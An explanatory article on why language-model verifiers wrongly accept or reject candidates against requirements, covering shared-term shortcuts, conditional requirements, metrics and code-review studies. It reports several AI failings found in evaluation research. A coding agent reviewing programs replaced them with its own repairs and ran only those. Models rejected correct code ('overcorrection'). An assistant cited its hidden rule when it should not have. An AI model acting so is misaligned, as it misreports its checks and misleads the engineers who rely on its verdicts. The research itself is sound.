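# How language-model verifiers mistake shared words for fulfilled requirements, and how error analysis finds it

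## What a language-model verifier decides and how shared words mislead it

A language-model verifier is a large language model prompted to judge whether one text, the candidate, meets a requirement given in another. A requirement is a statement of what a system, a text or a piece of work must do or contain. The verifier returns a verdict, usually yes or no. Engineers use verifiers on specifications and code, and developers of language models use them to grade answers, because reading thousands of pairs by hand would take too long. Verifiers sometimes wrongly return yes because the two texts share a term, even though the candidate does something else with that term.

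The plainest cases come from requirements engineering, the work of writing down and checking what a system must do. In *Exploring LLMs for Verifying Technical System Specifications Against Requirements*, Reinpold, Schieseck and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two weaker models a list of requirements and a written description of a workflow for planning energy use. One requirement called for an action named Set Optimization Horizon. The workflow had the word "Optimization" in its name and an action named Optimize Schedule, but no action with the required name, so the right verdict was no. Another requirement restricted who may perform the action Predict Price. The workflow had no such action, so the right verdict was "not applicable", meaning that the requirement's condition or subject does not occur in the candidate.

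In code review, the requirement describes a task and the candidate is a program. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, asked three models, "Does the code meet the requirement?" If the task were to return the second-largest number in a list, a function that returned the largest would not meet the requirement, even if a comment above it described it as returning the second-largest.

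Rubric grading applies the same question to another language model's output, with each criterion in the rubric serving as a requirement. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, give a condensed example from real data. A coding assistant had a hidden instruction not to reveal secret keys or mention the rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused and cited the rule as its reason. The criterion was that the assistant must not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The verifier returned yes because the assistant had refused to reveal secrets. The refusal met the related requirement to keep keys secret, but it failed this criterion because it cited the rule.

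Large engineering projects also record which requirement leads to which piece of work. A trace link is a recorded claim that one requirement or artefact covers or implements another. An artefact is any product of development, such as a design document or a test. The candidate is often a lower-level requirement. Stakeholders say what they want from the product, and engineers turn this into system requirements, which SEBoK's *System Requirement (glossary)*, a reference page for systems engineers, describes as a technical view of the same needs. Papers such as *Enhancing Requirements Traceability Link Recovery* (2026) call the two ends of a link the source artefact and the target artefact. A verifier can check links that engineers have already made or look for missing ones among all possible pairs.

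### A requirement and a candidate that share a word

The following pair is invented. It imitates the automotive requirements that Niu, Pan and colleagues studied in *TVR* (2025).

> **Requirement:** If IGN_STATUS is RUN and module M does not receive BRAKE_MSG for N message cycles, module M shall set the fault code.
>
> **Candidate:** Report lost communication if IGN_STATUS or DOOR_MSG is missing.

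IGN_STATUS carries the state of the ignition. BRAKE_MSG is a message that another control unit in the car sends at regular intervals, called message cycles. If several cycles pass without the message, something has probably failed, and the module stores a code for the mechanic to read.

| Part of the requirement | What it contains | What the candidate has |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger condition: when the requirement applies | IGN_STATUS is RUN | IGN_STATUS, but as a message to watch for |
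| Target content: what the candidate must cover | BRAKE_MSG does not arrive for N cycles | Nothing |
| Action: what must then happen | Set the fault code | Report lost communication |

The right verdict is no, because the candidate never checks for BRAKE_MSG. A verifier that returns yes because both texts mention IGN_STATUS has made an error that may be called the shared-term shortcut. It accepts a candidate for containing words from the requirement, regardless of how the candidate uses them. The requirement uses IGN_STATUS to determine when module M should look for a fault, whereas the candidate treats the absence of IGN_STATUS as the fault. The candidate would be a good match for a requirement about losing IGN_STATUS. Such lists of messages are normal, since one system requirement often covers several stakeholder requirements, each about a single message.

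Grammar does little to identify the target content, because IGN_STATUS and BRAKE_MSG both appear in the "if" clause, and an ordinary reader might call that whole clause the condition. BRAKE_MSG is the target content only because the engineers who use the link want to know whether the system watches that message. Niu and colleagues wrote this criterion into their prompt and told the model to ignore the rest of the requirement. Someone auditing the same documents for another purpose could choose the action as the target content, which would make some correct verdicts wrong. A verifier's mistakes can therefore be counted only after someone has decided what the candidate must cover.

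### Why shared words usually point the right way

Relying on shared words is a hard shortcut to catch because it often works, and for decades traceability tools were built on it. Guo, Steghöfer and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Processing for Requirements Traceability*, state the premise of the older search-based tools that two artefacts with very similar text probably belong together. A standard refinement, TF-IDF, weights each word by how often it occurs in a document and how rare it is elsewhere. The rarity factor is log₂(*n*/*d*), for a word that occurs in *d* of *n* documents. Suppose a project has 1,024 requirements, all of which contain IGN_STATUS and four of which contain BRAKE_MSG. IGN_STATUS then gets a factor of log₂ 1 = 0, and BRAKE_MSG gets log₂ 256 = 8. The weighting therefore ignores IGN_STATUS, the word that causes the trouble in the example. A language model that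 is given one pair at a time doesn't have these counts.

*Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) reports an audit in which word overlap was usually a good guide to whether a note conveyed a recorded value. The audit covered 17,722 pairs of a recorded value and a note that might convey it. A plain word matcher found a match in 56.5% of them, about 10,000 pairs. A language-model judge called 129 of those matches spurious and found that the note contradicted the value in another 64, so roughly 2% of the word matches were bad. That figure is rough because the notes are synthetic and a model supplied the labels.

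Natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, is closely related to verification and shows the same tendency. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) searched a large training set for cases in which every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. The second sentence followed from the first in 2,158 of these cases and did not in 261. A model that learned only to answer yes whenever the words matched would be right on 89% of them. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a newer dataset on Southeast Asian culture, was filtered to weaken this cue, but overlap still averaged 0.41 for sentences that follow, against 0.34 for contradictions and 0.30 for unrelated pairs.

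Training on data like this rewards the shortcut, and ordinary tests do not expose it. The four models that McCoy and colleagues trained did well on the usual test set. On sentences built so that the word rule gives the wrong answer, most scores were below 10%, where guessing would get 50%. In some of these sentences, the models took an "if" clause as fact. Those models were small by present standards, but *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) describes the same tendency in large ones. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) examined the internal representations of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models built to measure similarity of meaning. Sentences with the same words but different meanings were often closer together than true paraphrases were. The effect weakened in the later layers but did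 not disappear. A verdict depends on more than the distance between representations, so it takes controlled experiments to show that a shared word causes a given mistake.

Verification is also likely to be error-prone because shared words are evidence that two texts are about the same thing, which is weaker than evidence that one fulfils the other. Guo and colleagues point out that linked requirements may refine, duplicate, block or contradict each other, and that most tools do not distinguish these relations. Contradictory requirements can share nearly every word. When a verifier checks links made by engineers, most pairs with nothing in common have already been left out, so the bad links that remain probably look plausible.

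The explanation that comes with a verdict may not help much either. Guo and colleagues reprint an answer in which a Claude model accepted a link because one text described putting errors on an error queue and the other described how errors reach the queue. In that case, the texts share content as well as a term. But an answer in the same form would sound as convincing if the second text had mentioned the queue for an unrelated purpose.

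### Counting mistakes when most answers are yes

A false acceptance is a yes for a candidate that does not fulfil the requirement. A false rejection is a no for a candidate that does. Take 1,000 trace links, 900 of them valid, and a verifier with these invented results:

| | Link is valid | Link is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier returns yes | 880 | 60 (false acceptances) |
| Verifier returns no | 20 (false rejections) | 40 |

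Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, here 920 of 1,000, or 92%. Precision and recall are calculated separately for "yes" and "no". The precision of "yes" is the share of yes verdicts that are right, 880 of 940, or 93.6%. Its recall is the share of valid links that received a yes, 880 of 900, or 97.8%. For "no", precision is 40 of 60, or 66.7%, and recall is 40 of 100, or 40%. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 95.7% for "yes" and 50% for "no". Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, here 72.8%.

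A verifier that returned "yes" to everything on the same links would be right about all 900 valid ones. Its accuracy would be 90%, only two points below that of a verifier that found 40 bad links. Its F1 for "yes" would also look fine, at 94.7%, but its F1 for "no" would be zero, which would lower its macro-F1 to 47.4%. A verifier that accepts every pair with a term in common can behave almost like this one, and its accuracy will hardly show the problem.

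Real verifiers have achieved high accuracy while missing nearly all the invalid links. Of the 2,132 automotive links that Niu and colleagues checked, 1,913 were valid, so answering yes every time would be 89.7% accurate. Claude 2, a model from 2023, reached 90.57% without solved examples in its prompt, but caught only 2.45% of the invalid links. A text-similarity score with a cut-off was less accurate, at 86.3%, but caught 20% of them. Macro-F1 ranks the two more usefully, with 57.8% for the similarity score and 49.9% for Claude 2, although the researchers chose the cut-off after seeing the results on the same data. TF-IDF caught only 12% of the invalid links, even though it gives common words less weight.

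When a verifier searches for missing links, the imbalance is reversed, and most of the pairs it checks are unlinked. Guo and colleagues describe a NASA data set with 235 high-level and 220 low-level requirements. These make 51,700 possible pairs, of which only 361 are true links. A verifier that always answered no would be 99.3% accurate. One that accepted just 2% of the unlinked pairs would produce about 1,030 false acceptances, nearly three for every true link.

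Macro-F1 is also flawed, because it changes with the mix of valid and invalid links. If the verifier in the table kept its two recall figures but was tested on 500 valid and 500 invalid links, its macro-F1 would fall from 73% to 66%. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, therefore recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the two recalls, which stays at 68.9% in both settings. Their argument concerns people who use a verifier to compare rates. The verifier in the table accepts 97.8% of valid links and 60% of invalid ones, so if one project had ten percentage points more valid links than another, the measured gap would be only (0.978 − 0.6) × 10, or 3.8 points. Balanced accuracy rises and falls with the difference between those two acceptance rates. It also weighs both kinds of mistake equally, which not everyone wants. In one of their cases, a judge that finds 63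 of 83 violations with 133 false alarms scores higher than one that finds 47 with 69, but someone who has to read every alarm might reasonably prefer the second judge.

Models from early 2026 do well by this measure. On the benchmark of Peng and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7% on research reports, compared with a human reference score of 94.5%, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% on records of coding sessions, compared with 90.5%. One of the two main kinds of remaining error was treating fragmentary evidence as if it fully satisfied a criterion. Answering yes because of one shared term would be a narrow case of this error.

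Researchers attach "positive" and "negative" to opposite verdicts. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), a "false negative" is a violated property that a model passed as fine. The paper's 14 models produced 1,069 of these and 148 "false positives" when they checked properties of programs. Jin and Chen use "false negative" for good code that a model rejected, so a reader used to their terms would misread the 1,069 as rejections of good code.

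| Work | What counts as positive | A "false negative" is a |
|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | A valid link | False rejection |
| Jin and Chen | Code that meets the requirement | False rejection |
| Reinpold and colleagues | A requirement that the specification does not fulfil | False acceptance |
| *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* | A violated property | False acceptance |

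"False acceptance" and "false rejection" keep their meaning under either convention. For example, Reinpold and colleagues report that GPT-4o had a recall of 81% on their most complex specifications, which means the model failed to flag 19% of the unfulfilled requirements.

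## Trigger conditions and requirements that do not apply

Many requirements apply only in certain circumstances. To judge one, a verifier has to identify those circumstances, check whether they occur in the candidate, and then look for the required behaviour. It can go wrong at each step, and "yes" and "no" do not cover all the possible outcomes.

EARS, a notation for writing requirements, separates the parts of such a sentence. Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues (2009), in *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, developed it at Rolls-Royce while rewriting part of an aircraft-engine certification document whose long paragraphs mixed requirements with explanations and design advice. An EARS requirement has up to three parts, always in the same order. The optional precondition is a state that must already hold, the optional trigger is an event that sets the requirement off, and the required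 response is what the system must then do. The order is chronological, since a trigger has no effect unless the precondition already holds.

The notation has five basic patterns. The examples below are shortened from Mavin and colleagues and from EARS18, the page of a 2018 workshop on the notation.

| Pattern | Keyword | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquitous: always active | None | The control system shall prevent engine overspeed. |
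| State-driven: active during a state | While | While the aircraft is in flight, the control system shall keep fuel flow above a set minimum. |
| Event-driven: set off by an event | When | When the aircraft commands continuous ignition, the control system shall switch it on. |
| Unwanted behaviour: a reaction to a fault or other problem | If, then | If computed airspeed is unavailable, then the control system shall use modelled airspeed. |
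| Optional feature: only for products that have the feature | Where | Where the engine has overspeed protection, the control system shall test it before dispatch. |

Writers can combine the keywords in one requirement. A thrust reverser redirects an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing, and it must never open in the air. Mavin and colleagues therefore give two requirements for it. While the aircraft is on the ground, when the pilot commands reverse thrust, the control system shall enable the reverser. While the aircraft is in flight, if the pilot commands reverse thrust, the control system shall block it. The two requirements have the same trigger and nearly the same words, and only the precondition determines whether the system should enable or block the reverser.

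In EARS, the automotive requirement about BRAKE_MSG would read, "While IGN_STATUS is RUN, if module M does not receive BRAKE_MSG for N message cycles, then module M shall set the fault code." The original used a single "if" for both circumstances, but here the ignition state is a precondition and the missing message is a trigger. EARS uses "trigger" only for the event, so its terms don't match the division into trigger condition and target content. In this requirement, the trigger condition is what EARS calls the precondition, and the target content is what EARS calls the trigger.

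### Verdicts for "if C, the system shall do A"

When a requirement has the form "if C, do A" and the candidate is a record of what a system did, the right verdict depends on whether C occurred, whether the system did A, and whether "if" also means "only if".

| Did C occur? | Did the system do A? | Verdict if "if" means only "if" | Verdict if "if" means "if and only if" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Fulfilled | Fulfilled |
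| Yes | No | Violated | Violated |
| No | No | Not applicable | Fulfilled |
| No | Yes | Not applicable | Violated |

"If and only if" forbids A when C is absent, so the requirement applies in every case and "not applicable" is never a possible result. On the weaker reading, a logician might also call the last two rows fulfilled, because the implication C ⇒ A is true whenever C is false. Counting such cases as fulfilled can make a weak test look thorough. Suppose a test run covers 100 requirements, of which 60 never apply, 35 are fulfilled and 5 are violated. Counting the 60 as fulfilled gives a pass rate of 95%. Leaving them out gives 35 of 40, or 87.5%, and makes clear that the run provided no evidence about those 60.

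A specification or a program needs more thought than a record because it describes what can happen. If C can occur while a program runs but the program never checks for it, the program violates the requirement. If C cannot occur, perhaps because the product lacks the relevant part, the requirement does not apply. Something missing from the candidate can therefore justify either verdict. In the energy workflow of Reinpold and colleagues, for instance, the lack of Set Optimization Horizon was a violation, whereas the lack of Predict Price made a requirement inapplicable.

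Missing information differs from a requirement that does not apply. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) concerns models that compare patient records with the entry criteria of clinical trials, and uses the labels "met", "not met", "insufficient" and "not applicable". If a criterion limits a blood value and the record contains no blood test, "insufficient" would be the natural label. A criterion about pregnancy would not apply to a male patient. "Insufficient" describes the evidence, so a model's low confidence is not a reason to assign it. The labels also refer to the literal condition, so a patient who "meets" an exclusion criterion is disqualified.

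### Four ways to misread a condition

If the requirement is to enable the thrust reverser on the ground and the candidate only has the control system log every reverse thrust command, a verifier that accepts the candidate has mistaken the trigger for the target content. Logging the command does not enable the reverser, so this is a false acceptance. Accepting a trace link because both texts mention IGN_STATUS is the same mistake.

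Ignoring part of the condition has the same result. A candidate might enable the reverser whenever the pilot commands it, even in flight. Its trigger and response are correct, but it omits the precondition that the aircraft be on the ground. A verifier that compares only the responses would accept this candidate, even though it allows the in-flight deployment that Mavin and colleagues describe as potentially catastrophic.

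Verifiers can also report failures for requirements that do not apply. Suppose a thrust reverser must open when the pilot commands reverse thrust, and the candidate is the record of a flight that ends on a long runway, where the pilot never gives that command. A verifier that reports a failure because the reverser stayed shut has treated a conditional requirement as unconditional.

If an aircraft has no thrust reversers, a verifier that reports one as missing has wrongly called an inapplicable requirement violated. Reinpold and colleagues give a domestic example, in which every battery must have its own smart meter but the household has no battery. A verdict of "violated" could lead someone to install a meter for a battery that does not exist. An engineer handles an inapplicable requirement differently from one whose condition was not triggered. An aircraft with a reverser still needs a test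 in which the pilot uses it, but the engineer can drop the requirement for an aircraft without one. In a yes-or-no scheme that counts inapplicable requirements as fulfilled, calling either kind of requirement violated is a false rejection.

### How often models recognise that a requirement does not apply

Reinpold and colleagues measured this in autumn 2024. Their specifications described how households that both use and produce electricity plan their consumption. They wrote each workflow in ordinary language and drew it as a formal diagram. They wrote each requirement both as a sentence and as a constraint in OCL, a formal language for stating rules about such diagrams. Software then checked the diagrams against the constraints, so the correct verdicts did not depend on anyone's reading of the text.

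The researchers combined nine specifications, at three levels of complexity, with three lengths of requirement list, three prompts, two writing styles and four models. They ran each of the 648 combinations three times, for 1,944 evaluations. In every list, 20% of the requirements did not apply. The table gives each model's recall for these requirements.

| Model | Base prompt | Step-by-step instructions | Prompt with one worked example |
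|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52% | 90% | 98% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 4% | 75% | 91% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2% | 25% | 86% |

When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet called a requirement inapplicable, they were right at least 98% of the time with every prompt. Almost all their errors about applicability were therefore failures to recognise that a requirement did not apply. They may have wrongly reported some of these requirements as violated. With the base prompt, only 53% of the violations that Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported were real, compared with 92% when it had step-by-step instructions. This difference is consistent with that explanation, but the averages do not show which wrong verdict each inapplicable requirement received.

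Much of the improvement probably came from asking a clearer question. The base prompt asked whether the specification was valid, and Reinpold and colleagues think it did not clearly tell the models to point out inapplicable requirements. They consider this the likely reason for low recall on "non-fulfilled" requirements, but the explanation makes sense only for the inapplicable ones. The worked example described entirely different actions and actors, so the models could not copy its answers. Even so, the 99% score comes from tidy texts in which an action is either present or absent, and it may not hold where the reader has to infer whether a condition occurred.

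In 2026, Peng and colleagues read wrong verdicts on recorded coding sessions and found that GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, frequently turned optional or untriggered conditions into requirements. In an invented example, a rule requires a coding assistant to ask before deleting a file, and the verifier fails the assistant for not asking even though it deleted nothing. Peng and colleagues do not give a count of these errors, and GPT-5.4 still had the best score of the 18 models on coding sessions. On research reports, it tended to be too lenient, accepting partial reasoning and near matches, so an auditor cannot assume that a model that is strict on one kind of text will be strict on another.

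Some of the disagreement between GPT-5.4 and the human annotators could come from the lack of a verdict for rules that do not apply, though Peng and colleagues did not test this. The prompt allowed only "success", if the assistant clearly followed the rule, and "fail", if it clearly violated the rule or did not follow it when it should apply. An assistant that deletes nothing fits neither description well. The annotators also had only two labels, although they could flag unclear items. They were instructed to mark a criterion as satisfied only if there was affirmative evidence for it. Someone who applied that instruction literally to the file rule would fail the assistant too.

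### Models that avoid the verdict they may give

Adding a verdict to the prompt does not ensure that a model will use it. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied fact-checking, where the verifier compares a claim with a set of evidence and answers "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough information". One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but added a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. The dataset's verdict was "conflicting", but a panel of three models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

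Xu then tested four newer models on 150 claims with conflicting evidence. Mistral Small 4 chose a side in 21.3% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra in 29.3%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 30.0% and gpt-oss-120b in 48.0%. The prompt had described the "conflicting" verdict in detail, told the models not to replace it with "refutes", and included three examples of its use. With a neutral prompt that only named the four verdicts, the models chose a side in about 60% or more of the cases. The models also chose a side in 9% to 29% of cases on 35 claims with too little evidence.

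At least two of the models could often detect the conflict. Xu showed each model the same claim and evidence again, without its earlier verdict, and asked whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra identified both, and quoted a passage for each, in 29 of the 44 cases in which it had wrongly chosen a side. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. When the evidence pointed one way and the models had judged it correctly, they reported a conflict in only 7.5% and 11.6% of cases. The question did not work reliably enough with the other two models to support a conclusion. The question also drew attention to the conflict, so a model that detected it the second time may not have used it in its first verdict.

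Xu took the correct labels from existing datasets and did not complete a planned human check of them. The verdicts also did not include "not applicable", so the rates don't measure how often verifiers overlook inapplicable requirements. They are still a reason to test any verdict added to a prompt on cases where it is known to be correct. Reinpold and colleagues got nearly perfect use of "not applicable" with one worked example, while Xu's models, given three examples, still chose a side in a fifth to a half of the cases with conflicting evidence. Xu's task was much harder, since it required weighing evidence rather than finding that a named action was absent.

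Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, did include "not applicable". They wrote 12 criteria for conversations in which a helper supports a client, and phrased each in several ways. One version made the requirement conditional, as in "if the client has not asked for advice". Another stated the requirement first and added that it did not apply if the client had asked for advice. The two versions mean the same thing, so they should always receive the same verdict.

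Six inexpensive models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, judged Korean conversations by these criteria. They gave the two versions different verdicts in 11.0% of cases when the criteria were in English and 14.9% when they were in Korean. At least one verdict in each of these pairs must be wrong, so an 11% rate of disagreement means that at least 5.5% of the verdicts were errors, even without labelled answers to check against. Part of the disagreement is random variation, because the models did not always give the same verdict on identical requests. Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning switched on, changed its verdict in at most 2.2% of the constructed test cases, but 9.5% of its verdicts in the study were missing, mostly because its answers reached the length limit.

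Some of the constructed cases only hinted at the condition. A client who writes "I have no idea what to do next" may or may not be asking for advice. In the 36 cases of this kind, Han and Kim compared the verdicts with a strictly literal reading of the client's words. Between 43% and 92% of the verdicts matched that reading, depending on the model and the language of the criteria. GPT-5.4 nano matched it most often, while the two Gemini models departed from it about half the time. The study measures only consistency. Claude wrote the criteria and the test cases, and no human reviewed them beforehand, so the study cannot show which model interpreted the clients correctly.

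### When the requirement itself is unclear

We cannot expect a verifier to settle a question on which engineers disagree. Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021), in *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, surveyed 104 people who work with requirements, nearly all in Germany. Each participant read 12 conditional sentences. Four described an automatic car door, four came from aerospace documents, and four had abstract wording such as "if event A and event B, then event C". For each sentence, participants answered what follows if the condition does not occur.

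In 51% of the 1,248 answers, participants chose "not defined in the statement", which treats the condition as sufficient only. In 46.9%, they answered that the response does not occur without the condition, which makes the condition necessary as well. Participants disagreed even about the car door, whose behaviour most of them could picture. They treated the condition as necessary in 54.3% of those answers, and somewhat less often for the other sentences. They also disagreed whichever word the sentence used, "if", "when", "while" or "after".

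This split affects the last two rows of the verdict table. Suppose a requirement calls for an error message if the system detects an error, and the system displays the message when there is no error. About half of the participants' answers would make this a violation, and the other half would leave it open. If the test labels follow one reading and the verifier follows the other, an audit will record differences of interpretation as mistakes.

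Even EARS leaves some doubt about whether a system may respond when a requirement's conditions are not met. Mavin and colleagues write that the system must produce the response "if and only if" the precondition and trigger are true. Fischbach and colleagues take this as a logical equivalence, which rules out the response at other times. But the sentence concerns when the response is required, and an action that is not required may still be allowed. Fischbach and colleagues recommend stating what should happen when the condition is absent, for example with an "else" clause.

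Participants also disagreed about timing. Across all the sentences, 29.8% of answers placed the response at the same time as the condition, 20.1% immediately afterwards and 37.1% at some later point. The remaining 13% treated the order as irrelevant. Most participants took "while" to mean "at the same time", but "if" and "when" were less clear. If a log shows the error message ten seconds after the error, the correct verdict depends on which of these meanings the requirement's author intended.

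Sometimes the trigger is undefined. Zhou, Towey and Chen (2026), in *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements*, describe a requirement from the car maker NIO for a car's wireless hotspot to switch off automatically when the system was "not in use", with no definition of that phrase. They used Claude Opus 4.6 in two stages. One agent turned the requirements into checkable rules and listed any defects it found in the text, and another compared the rules with the code.

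The first agent marked the hotspot rule as low-confidence, but the second reported a high-confidence mismatch because the code switched off the hotspot after certain local signs of inactivity, without checking whether the whole system was in use. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the requirement, not the code, was defective. The second agent's high confidence depended on reading "the system" as the whole system, which the requirement had never established. Its report was still useful because it showed the narrower meaning the programmers had used, whereas a verdict of "violated" alone would have led someone to correct the code.

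In the wider analysis, the first agent reported issues in 75 of 222 items, including contradictions and other defects as well as undefined triggers. One password requirement gave an example that broke its own rules, and nobody had noticed for more than a year. A manual check of the rules for the wireless system found no incorrect ones. However, Zhou and colleagues did not measure how many rules or defects the agent missed, and they call the figures preliminary.

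Published scores for verifiers can leave out ambiguous or unverifiable requirements. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of their source criteria for these reasons before testing any models, since nobody could have labelled them consistently. An auditor working on live documents will still encounter such requirements, and may need a separate verdict for them so that a defect in the requirement does not count against the candidate.

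## Rejecting a true match because the wording differs

A candidate can fulfil a requirement without repeating any of its important words. A verifier that relies on shared terms is then likely to return no, so the same habit that causes false acceptances also causes false rejections. The earlier automotive requirement, which calls for a fault code if BRAKE_MSG stops arriving while IGN_STATUS is RUN, shows this when it meets a different candidate, also invented:

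> **Candidate:** Report lost communication if the brake controller's periodic frame times out.

A frame is a packet of data on the car's network. If this frame carries BRAKE_MSG, the candidate covers the target content and the verifier should accept it, even though the two texts share no signal name. The earlier candidate shared IGN_STATUS with the requirement, but the right verdict was no. A verifier that relies on shared signal names gets both pairs wrong. Making it stricter might correct the false acceptance but would not help with the false rejection.

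The candidate may also be more general than the requirement. "Report lost communication if any message on the chassis network is missing" covers BRAKE_MSG if that message travels on the chassis network. As with the frame, the verifier needs the project's list of messages to confirm this. Without that list, "no" is a reasonable answer, so an auditor should check what information the verifier had before attributing the error to the model.

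Niu and colleagues list differences in wording or structure among the reasons their models misjudged matching requirements. *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025) reports results on a related task, finding the requirements that a planned change affects. In a mobile-services project, the change descriptions often reused the words of the affected requirements. In a satellite project, they were less direct and shared fewer terms with the requirements. All five models did worse on the satellite project. Over 64 prompts, GPT-4o's median F2 score, which gives recall more weight than F1 does, was 0.78 for mobile services and 0.52 for the satellite. Wording may not be the only reason, because the satellite project also had more requirements to search and a smaller share of affected ones.

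### Correct programs that models reject

Most measurements of false rejection come from code review, where researchers can check a program by running it. Jin and Chen gave three models more than 700 correct Python programs from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. The first two are collections of short programming tasks, and QuixBugs is a collection of algorithms with known bugs and their corrections. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another asked for a verdict and an explanation, and the longest also asked for a repair if the verdict was no. The table gives the share of correct HumanEval programs that each model accepted.

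| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 22.0% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.1% | 56.7% | 53.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.0% | 69.5% | 67.0% |

GPT-4o's acceptance rate also fell by more than 30 percentage points on the other two collections. The other models' rates changed much less and did not always fall. On MBPP, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 56.9% of the programs when asked only for a verdict and 66.1% when it also had to explain.

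A verifier that accepted every program would have scored 100% on this test, because every program was supposed to be correct. The test therefore can't show whether GPT-4o had become better at finding faults or was just rejecting nearly everything. The same limit applies to the improved prompts that Jin and Chen tried on these programs.

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) paired each correct program with a faulty version and tested five models. With the verdict-only prompt, GPT-4o rejected 43 of the 164 correct HumanEval programs and accepted 4 of the faulty ones. With the longest prompt, it accepted no faulty programs but rejected 120 correct ones. Jin and Chen call this tendency to find fault with correct code "overcorrection". By contrast, when Mistral Small 3.1 was asked to explain, it made fewer false rejections on HumanEval, but its false acceptances more than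 doubled.

The rate of false rejections depends heavily on the set-up. GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct HumanEval programs in this study with the verdict-only prompt, compared with 48% in the earlier study.

### How many of the rejected programs were really correct

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment with six current, mostly small models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and checked the labels. The released MBPP tests defined their checks but never ran them, so any program that loaded would pass. The 533 MBPP pairs also covered only 91 tasks, so one wrongly labelled program could count against a model several times. One task was to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the program labelled correct returned 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7.

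Farrag first ran the programs against stronger tests, then searched for inputs on which the remaining "correct" programs failed. The search found 79 more faulty programs. The table shows how the average false rejection rate changed.

| Models and labels | Verdict only | With explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
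| Farrag's six models, after stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, after the search for failures | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The last two rows include Java versions of the HumanEval tasks, so the drop from the row above them isn't due to the labels alone. The figure in the last row may be slightly too low, because Farrag mostly looked for faults in programs that a model had rejected. Even so, many of the rejections by current models that looked false were correct. In 29 of the 39 programs that one round of checks found faulty, a model had already identified the defect.

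Faulty labels cannot explain all of GPT-4o's 120 rejections, since most of the correct HumanEval programs passed Farrag's checks. The longer prompt also raised the newer models' false rejections by about half, much as it had for the older ones, but from a far lower starting point. False acceptance barely changed, from 1.0% with the verdict-only prompt to 0.8% with the longest one.

A stronger model with tools had the same problem. Farrag had OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, review 300 HumanEval programs with permission to run code. The agent accepted none of the 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of the 143 that had passed the stronger tests, or 18%. Some of those 26 may be faulty, because this count predates the further corrections to the labels. In 168 of the 171 reviews in which the agent used commands, it replaced the program with its own repair and ran only the repair,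 so those runs could not show whether the original program failed.

### Hardware reviewers that catch bugs and reject good designs

Mistakes in hardware are expensive to correct after manufacture, so engineers simulate a design thoroughly, and a language model could review it before simulation. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each pair had a correct module and a faulty one for the same specification. Of the faulty modules, 97 were real failures by models that write Verilog, and engineers had introduced the faults in the other 17. Mahmud confirmed every label by simulation and removed six pairs in which the "faulty" module failed only because of how the simulator worked. The 12 models being tested saw one module at a time and could not run it.

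| Model | Faulty modules accepted | Correct modules rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

Eleven of the 12 models accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty modules. Together, the models made 325 false rejections and 59 false acceptances. GPT-4.1 missed very few bugs but rejected more than half of the correct designs, so counting only missed bugs would make it look much better than it was. A model that rejects so many designs will catch many bugs without understanding them, and Mahmud's audit of the explanations found that models sometimes rejected a faulty module correctly but cited a defect that didn't exist.

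Only one supposedly correct module was rejected by all 12 models, and the rejection was reasonable because the module disagreed with one entry in the specification's table of required outputs.

### Three causes of false rejection

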